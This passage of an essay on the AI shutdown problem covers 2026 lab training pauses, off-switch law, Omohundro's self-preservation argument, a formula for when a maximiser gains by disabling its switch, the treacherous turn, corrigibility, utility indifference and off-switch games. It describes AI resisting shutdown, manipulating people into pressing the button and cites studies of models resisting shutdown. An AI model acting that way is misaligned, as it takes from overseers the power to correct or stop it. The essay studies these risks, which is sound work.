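Both companies were able to stop some of their work afterwards. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of their training for several weeks. OpenAI went further after another incident on 20 September.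 The Press Trust of India reported that it stopped the training run involved and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

These pauses count against the strongest version of Kaczynski's argument, at least for now, because two companies in fierce competition voluntarily stopped valuable work. But they stopped the work that was easiest to stop, since a pause in training delays a future product while customers go on using the present ones. Kaczynski was writing about machines that already run things people cannot live without, and a company that had to withdraw such a machine from hospitals or power grids would face a much harder decision. The pauses also tested the companies' authority only over their own systems, whereas Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down requires rivals to agree.

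### What the law requires

The clearest legal duty to provide an off-switch is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used to choose staff, judge borrowers, or run critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because cutting the power at the wrong moment, such as during robotic surgery, can be dangerous.

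Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. But the lawmakers were thinking of a particular product in a particular workplace, and a stop button there does not stop copies elsewhere. The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models require developers to assess serious risks and report incidents, but do not similarly require a stop button.

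The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, which *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the kind of machine that worried the early writers, but it did not become law. The bill applied at first to AI models that had cost more than $100 million and taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, halting the training and every copy under their control. The requirement excluded copies outside their control, since no developer could promise to stop those. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which relates to Kaczynski's concern that people might depend on machines too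 much to turn them off. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

The state laws that followed required less. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. These reports may help officials notice a danger sooner, but neither law requires developers to prove that they can shut down their models.

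Demands for an AI off-switch were very hard to find in the 2000s but are easy to find now. In 2026, President Trump spoke in favour of an AI kill switch. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, then said that Trump was "exactly right" and that advanced systems needed "a robust off-switch". No US federal law yet requires one.

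## Why a machine might prevent its own shutdown

Knight Capital's trading program lost the firm a large amount of money, but it did nothing to stop anyone from turning it off. In 2007 and 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a more capable machine would probably try to prevent its own shutdown, even if its designers had given it a harmless goal and never thought about self-preservation. If he was right, people could notice the danger in time and have full authority to turn the machine off, but find that the switch no longer worked.

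### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build AI that could improve itself. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, he described a program whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible (Omohundro, 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). The programmer only meant to write a chess program, he said, and "the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off!" The program can't win any more games once somebody shuts it off, so almost any action that prevents a shutdown serves its goal.

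A program that picks actions by how much chess they lead to will favor actions that keep it running, because these lead to more chess. Staying on is an instrumental goal, one that is useful for achieving almost any final goal. The program can "want" to stay on in this sense without fearing death or enjoying existence.

Omohundro (2013) wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* that roboticists often told nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" He replied that a chess-playing robot would have a reason to permanently stop a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it, even by murder, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. It would also have a reason to store copies of itself in different places, so that people would find it harder to reach them all. It would resist reprogramming too, because a change to its goal, such as adding checkers, would lead it to play less chess.

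A real machine might not choose its actions this way. Omohundro was describing what economists call a rational agent, or maximiser, which gives every outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop the same drives, because self-improvement would gradually turn them into maximisers even if their designers hadn't built them that way.

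Omohundro's reason was that other ways of making choices waste resources. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. He also recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this habit only if many birds lived among shiny bumpers. A machine that could inspect its own code could look for such weaknesses in advance and remove them.

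This part of the argument shows only that an agent that never wastes resources in these ways must behave as if it were maximising something. That could be obedience, or switching off on request, as well as chess victories. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) state the claim more cautiously. They expect machines to turn themselves into rational agents if the machines understand these principles and "wish to act efficiently", which allows for machines that don't.

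Omohundro allowed for exceptions, calling the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two unusual cases. If two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one might destroy itself so that the stronger one can pursue the goal alone. An AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible might also have little reason to keep running.

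A simple count suggests why few goals would lead a machine to prefer being off. Suppose a machine can end up in one of a hundred states, 99 of which it can reach only by staying on. If its goal ranks the states at random, being off ranks first only one time in a hundred. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved a much more general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The theorem shows that most goals are unsafe in this respect. But designers don't choose goals at random, and the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to find one of the exceptions.

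### When resistance pays

The argument is easy to put in numbers. Let *V* be the value to the machine of finishing its task, *p* the probability that somebody shuts it down first, and *c* the cost of disabling the switch. If the machine leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − *p*) × *V*. If it disables the switch, it gets *V* − *c*. A pure maximiser therefore disables the switch whenever

*p* × *V* > *c*

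If completing a task is worth 100 units to a machine and the chance of shutdown is 1%, the machine gains by disabling the switch whenever doing so uses up less than 1 unit. When the machine has a great deal to gain, even a small chance of shutdown can be reason enough to disable the switch. A machine that expects to make a billion paperclips would give up almost a thousand of them to remove a one-in-a-million risk of shutdown.

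The formula also shows when a maximiser would leave the switch alone. *V* is really the value the machine would lose by being off. If it will finish its task in the next second, or if its owners would start another copy to finish the job, it loses very little. A machine that answers one question at a time has much less reason to resist than one managing a company for the next ten years.

The operators may also notice the attempt and shut the machine down anyway. If the probability of this is *q*, disabling the switch is worthwhile for the machine only if (*p* − *q*) × *V* is greater than *c*. A clumsy machine that is more likely to provoke a shutdown than to prevent one does better to leave the switch alone. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety, because *q* falls as the machine becomes more capable. A machine could cooperate for years and then, without any change in its goal,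 stop cooperating once it was likely to succeed. Bostrom later called this a "treacherous turn".

A machine that maximises an objective gains more by disabling its off-switch as its work becomes more valuable, and its owners also become less willing to use the switch.

### Is the machine a maximiser?

Greg Fish, a programmer, took the opposite view from Omohundro. In *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (World of Weird Things, 2011), he wrote that he knew from his own work that a simple switch can turn off any robot whose programmer hasn't programmed it to avoid this. A chess program is connected to the robot's body only through several layers of other software. It would have no information about the settings that control the hardware unless somebody programmed it to reach them. Fish said he would fear the programmer much more than the robot.

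This objection denies the premise, because Fish had in mind a program that follows instructions somebody wrote, whereas Omohundro's robot searches for whatever will serve its goal. Fish is right about ordinary chess programs. They may examine millions of board positions, but none of these represents someone pulling out the plug, so the programs never compare *p* × *V* with *c*.

His objection is less convincing today when applied to other machines. Language models learn about operating systems and off-switches from the text they train on, and companies now let them operate computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without needing a programmer to write out the steps. In a 2026 paper cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that some leading language models resist shutdown when they have an unfinished task. Researchers dispute whether such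 results show a drive to keep running or only confusion about which instruction takes priority.

Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, objected on different grounds. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview with him for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody explicitly programs it to preserve itself. In a later *Scientific American* article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced the human survival instinct to evolution. Machines have not evolved, so on this view they can be very intelligent without that instinct.

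LeCun is probably right that intelligence does not bring an instinct for self-preservation, but Omohundro never said it did. Omohundro's robot protects itself because it can't win games when it is off. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, made the same point about a household robot: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". LeCun's argument works better against Berglas, who expected selection to produce AIs that were good at surviving. To answer Omohundro, LeCun needs his further claim that only a foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Here he accepts that the machine may be a maximiser and proposes to change what it maximises.

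Some commenters on singularitarian forums thought a stop button would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI with all human values, because programmers would only have to give the machine one simple goal, to stop on request or at a set time. One of them asked how hard it could be to tell a program to count to 1,000 and then stop. A machine that really had the goal of stopping would do everything it could to make sure it shut down.

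Others replied that the hard part was giving a machine any chosen goal, and that stopping is harder than it sounds. By the time the machine stops, it may have written other programs, hired people or persuaded them of its ideas. A defender of the stop button suggested that the machine should treat its helpers as parts of its own body and end their work before switching itself off. This is sensible, but the machine would have to know what counts as a helper.

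A forum commenter also attacked the premise, arguing that nobody runs their whole life by maximising a single number, so there was no reason to design a machine's mind that way. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, summarises Omohundro's argument as the claim that, for a goal-seeking system, the ends always justify the means. That is a fair description of a pure maximiser, but people usually pursue their goals within limits. A machine might too, although it is difficult to say exactly what the limits are.

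### Paying a machine to shut down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to write down a goal that would make a maximiser accept an off-switch. They called a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. This includes not deceiving its programmers and repairing safety measures that break, or at least reporting them. Shutdown is the crudest kind of correction, so they started there. They wanted a utility function with these properties:

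1. The machine shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It makes sure that any machines it builds, including new versions of itself, also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

The obvious approach is to reward the machine for shutting down. If the reward is *S*, the machine loses only *V* − *S* when it is shut down, and it disables the switch when *p* × (*V* − *S*) is greater than *c*. Suppose the task is worth 100, the chance of shutdown is 10%, and the machine loses 2 by disabling the switch. With no reward, disabling the switch gains the machine 10 on average, so it does so. With a reward of 50, the gain is 5, which is still more than 2. With a reward of 90, the gain is only 1, so the machine leaves the switch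 alone.

Raising the reward for being shut down above 100 makes shutdown worth more to the machine than finishing the task. With a reward of 150, the machine can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 105 if it does nothing about the button, and 150 if it can get somebody to press it. If it can't reach the button itself, its best option may be to frighten people into pressing it. Soares and colleagues warn that such a machine might do harm on purpose to convince its programmers to shut it down.

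*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building machines that want to be shut down. If such a machine can reach its own off-button, it will press it. The desire for shutdown would also work as a tripwire, because a machine that escaped human control would turn itself off. The paper argues that the risk of the machine manipulating people is not so serious. But if the owners want any work from the machine, they have to keep the button out of its reach until the job is done, which gives it a reason to pressure them.

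Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. They compared this approach to taking a toaster design that would burn the bread and adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Yudkowsky, one of the paper's authors, had earlier made a similar criticism of safeguards that a machine has a reason to get around.

### Making a machine indifferent

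If too small a reward makes the machine resist shutdown and too large a reward makes it seek shutdown, the natural solution is to set the reward exactly equal to the value of carrying on. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, had already worked out a version of this in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. Normally the AI would have to seize the detonator or control the person holding it. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as getting away with the betrayal, it would do neither, because the extra step would only make its plan more likely to fail.

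The idea is attractive because the designers don't have to understand the AI's goal. They only need to adjust the value of the futures in which the explosion happens so that it equals, on average, the value of the futures in which it doesn't. The adjustment does not make the AI less likely to betray people, but it leaves them with a working detonator.

Soares and colleagues pointed out that a fixed reward for shutting down would soon stop matching what the machine expected to gain by staying on. For example, a machine that started out indifferent might win the lottery, which would give it a new reason to stay on. In their version, the reward changes with every action so that it always makes up for the expected gain. They proved that such a machine shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not sacrifice any of its normal goal merely to change the chance of a press.

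But the compensation has side effects. A machine running a building site might write the software for its cranes and diggers. Making them halt safely when somebody presses the button would take a little extra work. The machine won't do this work, however small, because the compensation makes up for anything that goes wrong after a shutdown. It obeys the button itself but builds other machines that don't, so it fails the fourth requirement.

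The second problem is that the machine can gain by arranging to be shut down when things go badly. Suppose its goal gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it can expect 5. But it could build an arm that presses its off-button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value of not being shut down is 10. The compensation for shutdown has to match that value, so the machine gets 10 after tails as well. It now expects 10 instead of 5, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. Similarly, a machine running something important might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

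These problems arise from one way of combining two goals in a maximiser, so they don't rule out a corrigible machine. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might require giving up utility maximisation altogether. The button was a small test case for correction in general, and even that case remained unsolved. They stressed that they were not planning to attach literal buttons to real machines.

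### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would happen if a machine was trying to do what a person wanted but was uncertain what that was. This approach differs from rewarding a machine for accepting shutdown.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. Only the human knows which. The robot can bypass the off-switch and act immediately, or it can switch itself off, which is worth nothing to either of them. It can also tell the human its plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

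Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Its options are worth:

- **acting at once:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- **switching itself off:** 0
- **deferring to a human who always judges rightly:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does twice as well by leaving the switch alone, because the human will use it only when the action is bad. The robot learns something about what the human wants from being switched off. It would still have a reason to put up a lightning rod, because it would learn nothing from being destroyed by lightning.

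Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

Deferring to the human is worth more than the 4 the robot gets by bypassing the switch only while the human's error rate, *e*, is below one third. Deferring is worth 6.8 if the human is wrong one time in ten, but only 2 if the human is wrong half the time, in which case the robot does better to bypass the switch.

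The limit of one third depends on how confident the robot is. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's confidence changes.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
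| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never pays |

The robot has less reason to keep the switch as it becomes more confident about what people want. If it is certain, bypassing the switch is the better choice even if humans make only one error in a million. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might give an adult's judgment about as little weight as the car gives the toddler's.

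The paper's own model of human error is somewhat more optimistic than a fixed *e*. It assumes that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, so they are unlikely to allow a disaster or block something extremely valuable. This is reasonable for dangers that people can recognise, but people can also make very large mistakes about things they don't understand.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the extra uncertainty gives the robot a stronger incentive to defer but makes it less useful, because it gets worse at choosing what to propose. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to make its robot more confident.

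### What the robot knows and the human doesn't

In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. If the robot could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out whether the action was good, and then decide for itself. Suppose that doing so in the example above reduced its payoff by 1. It would then get 8 − 1 = 7, which is better than deferring to anyone who makes mistakes more than about 8% of the time.

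Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper doubt a year earlier. They described a machine that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. If people tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them, it would still resist, because its designers had not made it uncertain whether internal satisfaction was the right goal. Uncertainty protects people only if it covers the designers' mistakes, including ones they haven't thought of.

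*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. For example, a medical robot may be about to give a patient a drug that an old test suggests is dangerous. The robot has a newer test result showing that the drug is safe, but the doctor hasn't seen it. If the robot can't share the result, a perfectly rational doctor will stop it, and the patient will go untreated. The robot can serve the doctor's aims better by bypassing the switch, even though neither of them has made a mistake. The paper shows that an AI can always defer to a human who is perfectly rational and fully informed, but never needs to defer if it is fully informed itself.

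This is worrying because people would build a superintelligence to know things they don't. Better communication would help in the medical example. It would help less if the machine's reasons were too complicated for anyone to follow, or if people had good grounds not to believe it.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that must estimate a person's preferences from what the person communicates, much as a machine-learning system would. The robot never disables its off-switch when the human is fully rational. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain, and even then not always. In the numerical example, a robot that is only 80% confident still bypasses a human who is wrong 40% of the time.

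### Recent proposals

In the off-switch game, the robot accepts shutdown because it can learn from the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage for a machine whatever its goal is, and the off-switch game as an exception that holds only if the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated and human decisions are a good enough guide to what people want. Much of the theoretical work of 2025 and 2026 is on how to design a machine that would accept shutdown even when these conditions fail.

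*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) helps to explain why the search has been so difficult. It proves that no single reward that a machine adds up over time can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every situation of a certain class. In these situations, the machine can either switch off and receive nothing more, or tamper with its reward so that it always receives more than twice the most it could otherwise get at any moment. A machine that maximises its total reward therefore has a strong reason to tamper and stay on. The paper's remedy is to keep several values separate and rank them, placing deference to people above the machine's task.

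*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a similar approach. With ordinary utilities, enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another, so there is some number of paperclips for which a maximiser would disable its off-switch. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one. If keeping the switch ranks above paperclips in this way, *c* is larger than *p* × *V* however many paperclips are at stake. But Soares and colleagues warned that a machine ordered to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

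The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed machines with incomplete preferences, which would not need to be uncertain about their goals. For any given shutdown day, such a machine would prefer more paperclips to fewer. But it would have no preference between stopping on Tuesday and stopping on Wednesday, however many paperclips each involved. Disabling the switch would leave it with fewer paperclips whichever day it stopped, without getting it anything it preferred.

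Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one pays a pound more, but an extra pound won't decide the matter for someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music. This inability to rank some options makes Thornley's machine less sensitive to small changes than Armstrong's, which needed exactly the right compensation.

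Omohundro's argument suggests the objection that a self-improving machine might close any gaps in its preferences and become an ordinary maximiser. It might do so because the gaps could lead it to swap a long run for a short one, then swap back for a slightly worse long run, losing something for nothing. However, it could avoid this loss without changing its preferences by remembering what it had given up and refusing anything worse.

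It is also unclear what people should ask of a machine. Thornley wants it to shut down when somebody presses the button, and not to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing it, because a machine whose actions would lead to a catastrophe should be able to encourage people to shut it down. The paper also replaces the button with any kind of request to stop, and requires only that the machine not try to prevent such requests in specified circumstances. This is easier to achieve and probably closer to what people want, since there are bad times to stop. But somebody has to specify the circumstances correctly, and a machine trying to stay on could exploit any mistake.

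All these designs assume that engineers can choose a machine's preferences, which they can't do directly with language models because the models' behaviour comes from training. *The Veto Variable* describes a more hopeful possibility, which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, corrigibility might become a stable state that the machine tends to return to after small disturbances.

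Training a machine to accept correction could work without anyone writing down the right utility function. But trainers can reward only the behaviour they see. A machine that defers because it is disposed to accept correction gets the same reward as one that defers because its trainers would catch it resisting. The two would behave differently only when a machine had a good chance of getting away with resistance.

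## Stopping earlier: giving up research, limiting computers, regulating machines

By the time people need to switch a machine off, they may depend on it too much to do so, or it may be able to stop them. Several critics therefore wanted to act before anyone built a dangerous machine. Bill Joy proposed giving up some kinds of research, and Bill McKibben wanted society to decide that it had enough technology. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw faster computer chips, and Bill Hibbard wanted governments to regulate intelligent machines.

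Acting early avoids a contest with a superior intellect, which Kurzweil thought people would lose. But somebody still has to enforce the limits on other people, who may hide their work or refuse to take part, and deal with countries that never agreed to those limits.

### Joy's relinquishment

Joy chose relinquishment after rejecting two alternatives. One was to leave Earth, using probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, most of humanity, and he expected the travellers' problems to follow them. The probes would also be self-copying machines, which he already feared.

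The other option was to build defensive shields. Joy compared them to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had said that even a very expensive local defence might let a few percent of the missiles through. Letting a few percent through would be worse with replicators, because a single survivor can make more. Joy also thought that shields against robots and engineered organisms would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as having no shield. The claim about danger is too sweeping, because some defences, such as air filters, can't cause the harm they protect against.

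Joy's remaining option was to limit dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not specify which kinds. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper profile, noted that Joy offered few practical measures beyond the proposal itself. But Joy described some precedents and a way to catch cheats.

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries. He argued that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer not developing them. The same reasoning fits today's AI quite well, because training a leading model is very expensive, while copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

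Two treaties followed, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The chemical treaty has inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, although Syria had not declared everything.

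Both treaties also restrict less than Joy proposed. They ban weapons but leave chemists and biologists free to do nearly all of their research, whereas Joy wanted to restrict technologies that companies were developing for profit. He admitted that this was harder than controlling nuclear technology in 1945, when military and commercial uses were fairly easy to separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity. Even so, the United Nations never adopted a 1946 United States proposal to place dangerous nuclear work under an international agency, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

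Joy reasoned that compliance is harder to verify when forbidden work looks like permitted work. Inspectors would therefore need broad access to computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal trade secrets, so he wanted new legal protection for their intellectual property. He also expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. AI is a difficult case by this reasoning, because engineers can use the same chips and much of the same code to train a model that designs medicines or one that designs weapons.

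Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. Insiders can recognize what a project is for even when inspectors can't. But refusing to take part achieves little on its own. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and the project continued without him. An oath is more useful if it leads people to speak up and someone with the power to stop the work listens.

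Joy, the best-known advocate of relinquishment, applied the rule to himself. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous. He could imagine reaching that conclusion but had not yet done so.

### How much McKibben would forbid

Hibbard wrote that McKibben wanted a total ban on the radical new technologies. Reason's *Enough Already*, a hostile review of McKibben's *Enough*, likewise claims he wanted to stop biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics "in their tracks".

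*Enough* is more selective than that, at least about genetics. McKibben accepted somatic gene therapy, which changes some of an existing patient's cells, as medicine. He wanted to forbid germline engineering, which changes an embryo and so passes the change on to all its descendants. The publisher's description on Goodreads is advertising, but its promise of a way to avoid the worst consequences "while still enjoying the fruits" of the new science fits this distinction. A similar line is much harder to draw in robotics, because machines become more capable by degrees, whereas an embryo either has edited genes or doesn't.

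McKibben wanted people to set the limits through democratic politics, and he cited past and present examples as proof that societies can turn a technology down. In the early fifteenth century the Chinese admiral Zheng He led fleets of 300 ships as far as Arabia and Africa. Later emperors burned the fleet and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. Japan's rulers kept firearms away from their subjects for two centuries. The Amish in the United States still decide together which new technologies to accept.

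Reason replies that China and Japan were autocracies whose rulers protected their own power. The samurai disliked guns because any peasant could use one. The Amish choose freely, but they let everyone else choose differently, and the review concludes that McKibben should do the same.

This is a reasonable answer about enhancing children, though McKibben expected competition to pressure parents who refused. It doesn't work for a machine that might kill everyone, because an Amish farmer would die along with the people who built it. Japan's example also shows how a national ban can end. It did without modern weapons while it kept most foreigners out, but American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports.

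McKibben's kind of ban has since been tested in germline engineering. Dozens of countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a court later jailed him for three years. The rules failed to stop a small, secretive team, and the world learned of the experiment largely because He wanted recognition. The ban has mostly worked, since no industry followed, but a single violation might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

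### Berglas's ban on faster chips

Berglas thought it was hopeless to control software, because once researchers came close to AI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the job. Chip production is easier to control because it requires ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams of specialists, and nobody can do it in a garage. He proposed making it illegal to produce faster chips, to deprive any AI of computing power.

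Berglas took the control of nuclear fuel as his model. He wrote that making an atomic bomb is relatively easy for someone who has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but making the fuel is much harder. Governments therefore guard the fuel. Berglas asked whether people would welcome a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium. He thought they would refuse to have plutonium scattered throughout society, and he wanted them to feel the same way about powerful processors.

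The controls on nuclear fuel have worked moderately well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. North Korea is one of them, so the controls do not always stop a determined government. Advanced chips may be easier to control because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Berglas did not say who would inspect the factories or what would happen to a country that built its own.

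He admitted that existing computers might already be powerful enough for an AI, especially if somebody combined them into a supercomputer or a botnet. Ideally, he wrote, people would make new processors weaker and destroy the old ones. He thought they would lose very little, because a 10 megahertz processor with 1 megabyte of memory, about a thousandth as powerful as the computers of his day, could run almost all of the most useful applications, except perhaps games with elaborate graphics. Ordinary desktop computers had been about that powerful in 1990, and he remembered them as very functional.

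That is true of writing letters and keeping accounts, but people would lose much more than a few games. One photograph from a modern phone can take up more than a megabyte, and people would also lose video calls, detailed weather forecasts and most genetic research.

Weak chips can also work together. Berglas thought ten thousand desktop computers would match the power of a human brain, so it would take about ten million of the weaker ones. Connecting that many would be slow, expensive and hard to hide, so the ban would still help. But inspectors would have to count the chips as well as test them.

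Better software would gradually weaken the limit. Cunningham and colleagues found that the efficiency of AI algorithms had roughly tripled every year. At that rate, programmers would make up for a thousandfold cut in computing power in a little over six years. It would probably take much longer, because they need large computers to find and test their improvements. Berglas claimed only that his ban might delay disaster by a few decades or centuries.

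### Hibbard's regulation

Hibbard wanted people to have intelligent machines that were designed not to want to harm humans and were subject to government rules backed by a public movement. For intelligent weapons, he proposed treaties like those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He also wanted people to specify which values they hoped to preserve, instead of trying to keep the world exactly as it was.

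Under regulation, the public would give up less than under Joy's or Berglas's plan, since people would keep their computers and most of the benefits of AI, but inspectors would have a harder job. An inspector can crash a car to see whether it protects its passengers, but checking a machine's goals requires working out what the machine would do if it could get away with harming people.

Consumer-safety laws also tend to come after accidents. The United States passed its first major federal car-safety law in 1966, more than half a century after cars began killing Americans. As Bostrom pointed out, nobody can learn about extinction this way. Hibbard's public movement would have to form before the disaster it was meant to prevent, perhaps in response to smaller ones.

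### The competition objection

Before any of these proposals appeared, Vinge had argued that a ban would only let someone else reach the Singularity first, however frightened governments were.

Vinge assumed that governments would rather win the race than have no race. Whether that is true depends on how dangerous they think the machine is. Suppose two rival countries value winning at +10 and losing at −10, and each has an even chance of winning if both race. If either country builds the machine, there is some risk of a disaster, which both value at −100 regardless of who wins. If both stop, each gets 0. The table shows the expected value for one country.

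| This country | Its rival | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Stops | +7.8 | −12 |
| Stops | Races | −11.8 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −2 | −20 |

If the risk is 2%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so Vinge is right, and a ban will fail unless somebody punishes cheats. If the risk is 20%, a country should still race if its rival is racing, but should stop if it is sure its rival has stopped. The best response to a rival that has stopped changes at a risk of about 9%. Terrified governments would therefore continue only if they couldn't check on each other.

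These numbers are invented, and a real race has more than two competitors, who may disagree about the risk. A single government or company that estimates the risk at 2% could keep everyone else racing.

In his Extropy Institute essay, Max More argued that checking compliance with a ban would be impossible. The world had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that also offered enormous benefits. He argued that enforcing a ban by coercion would only turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would obey it and leave the technology to the hateful and authoritarian.

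The history of biological weapons partly supports More. The Soviet Union cheated after the United States had stopped. But cheating did not bring it victory, in part because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that secretly built a superintelligence, and managed to control it, might be harder to deter.

However, cheating in AI may be harder to hide than More expected. In 2000 it seemed possible that a few programmers with ordinary computers would build the first superintelligence. The leading models of 2026 need huge data centres, which use so much electricity that satellites and power companies can find them. If better algorithms make such data centres unnecessary, More's objection will be much stronger.

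### Selective relinquishment

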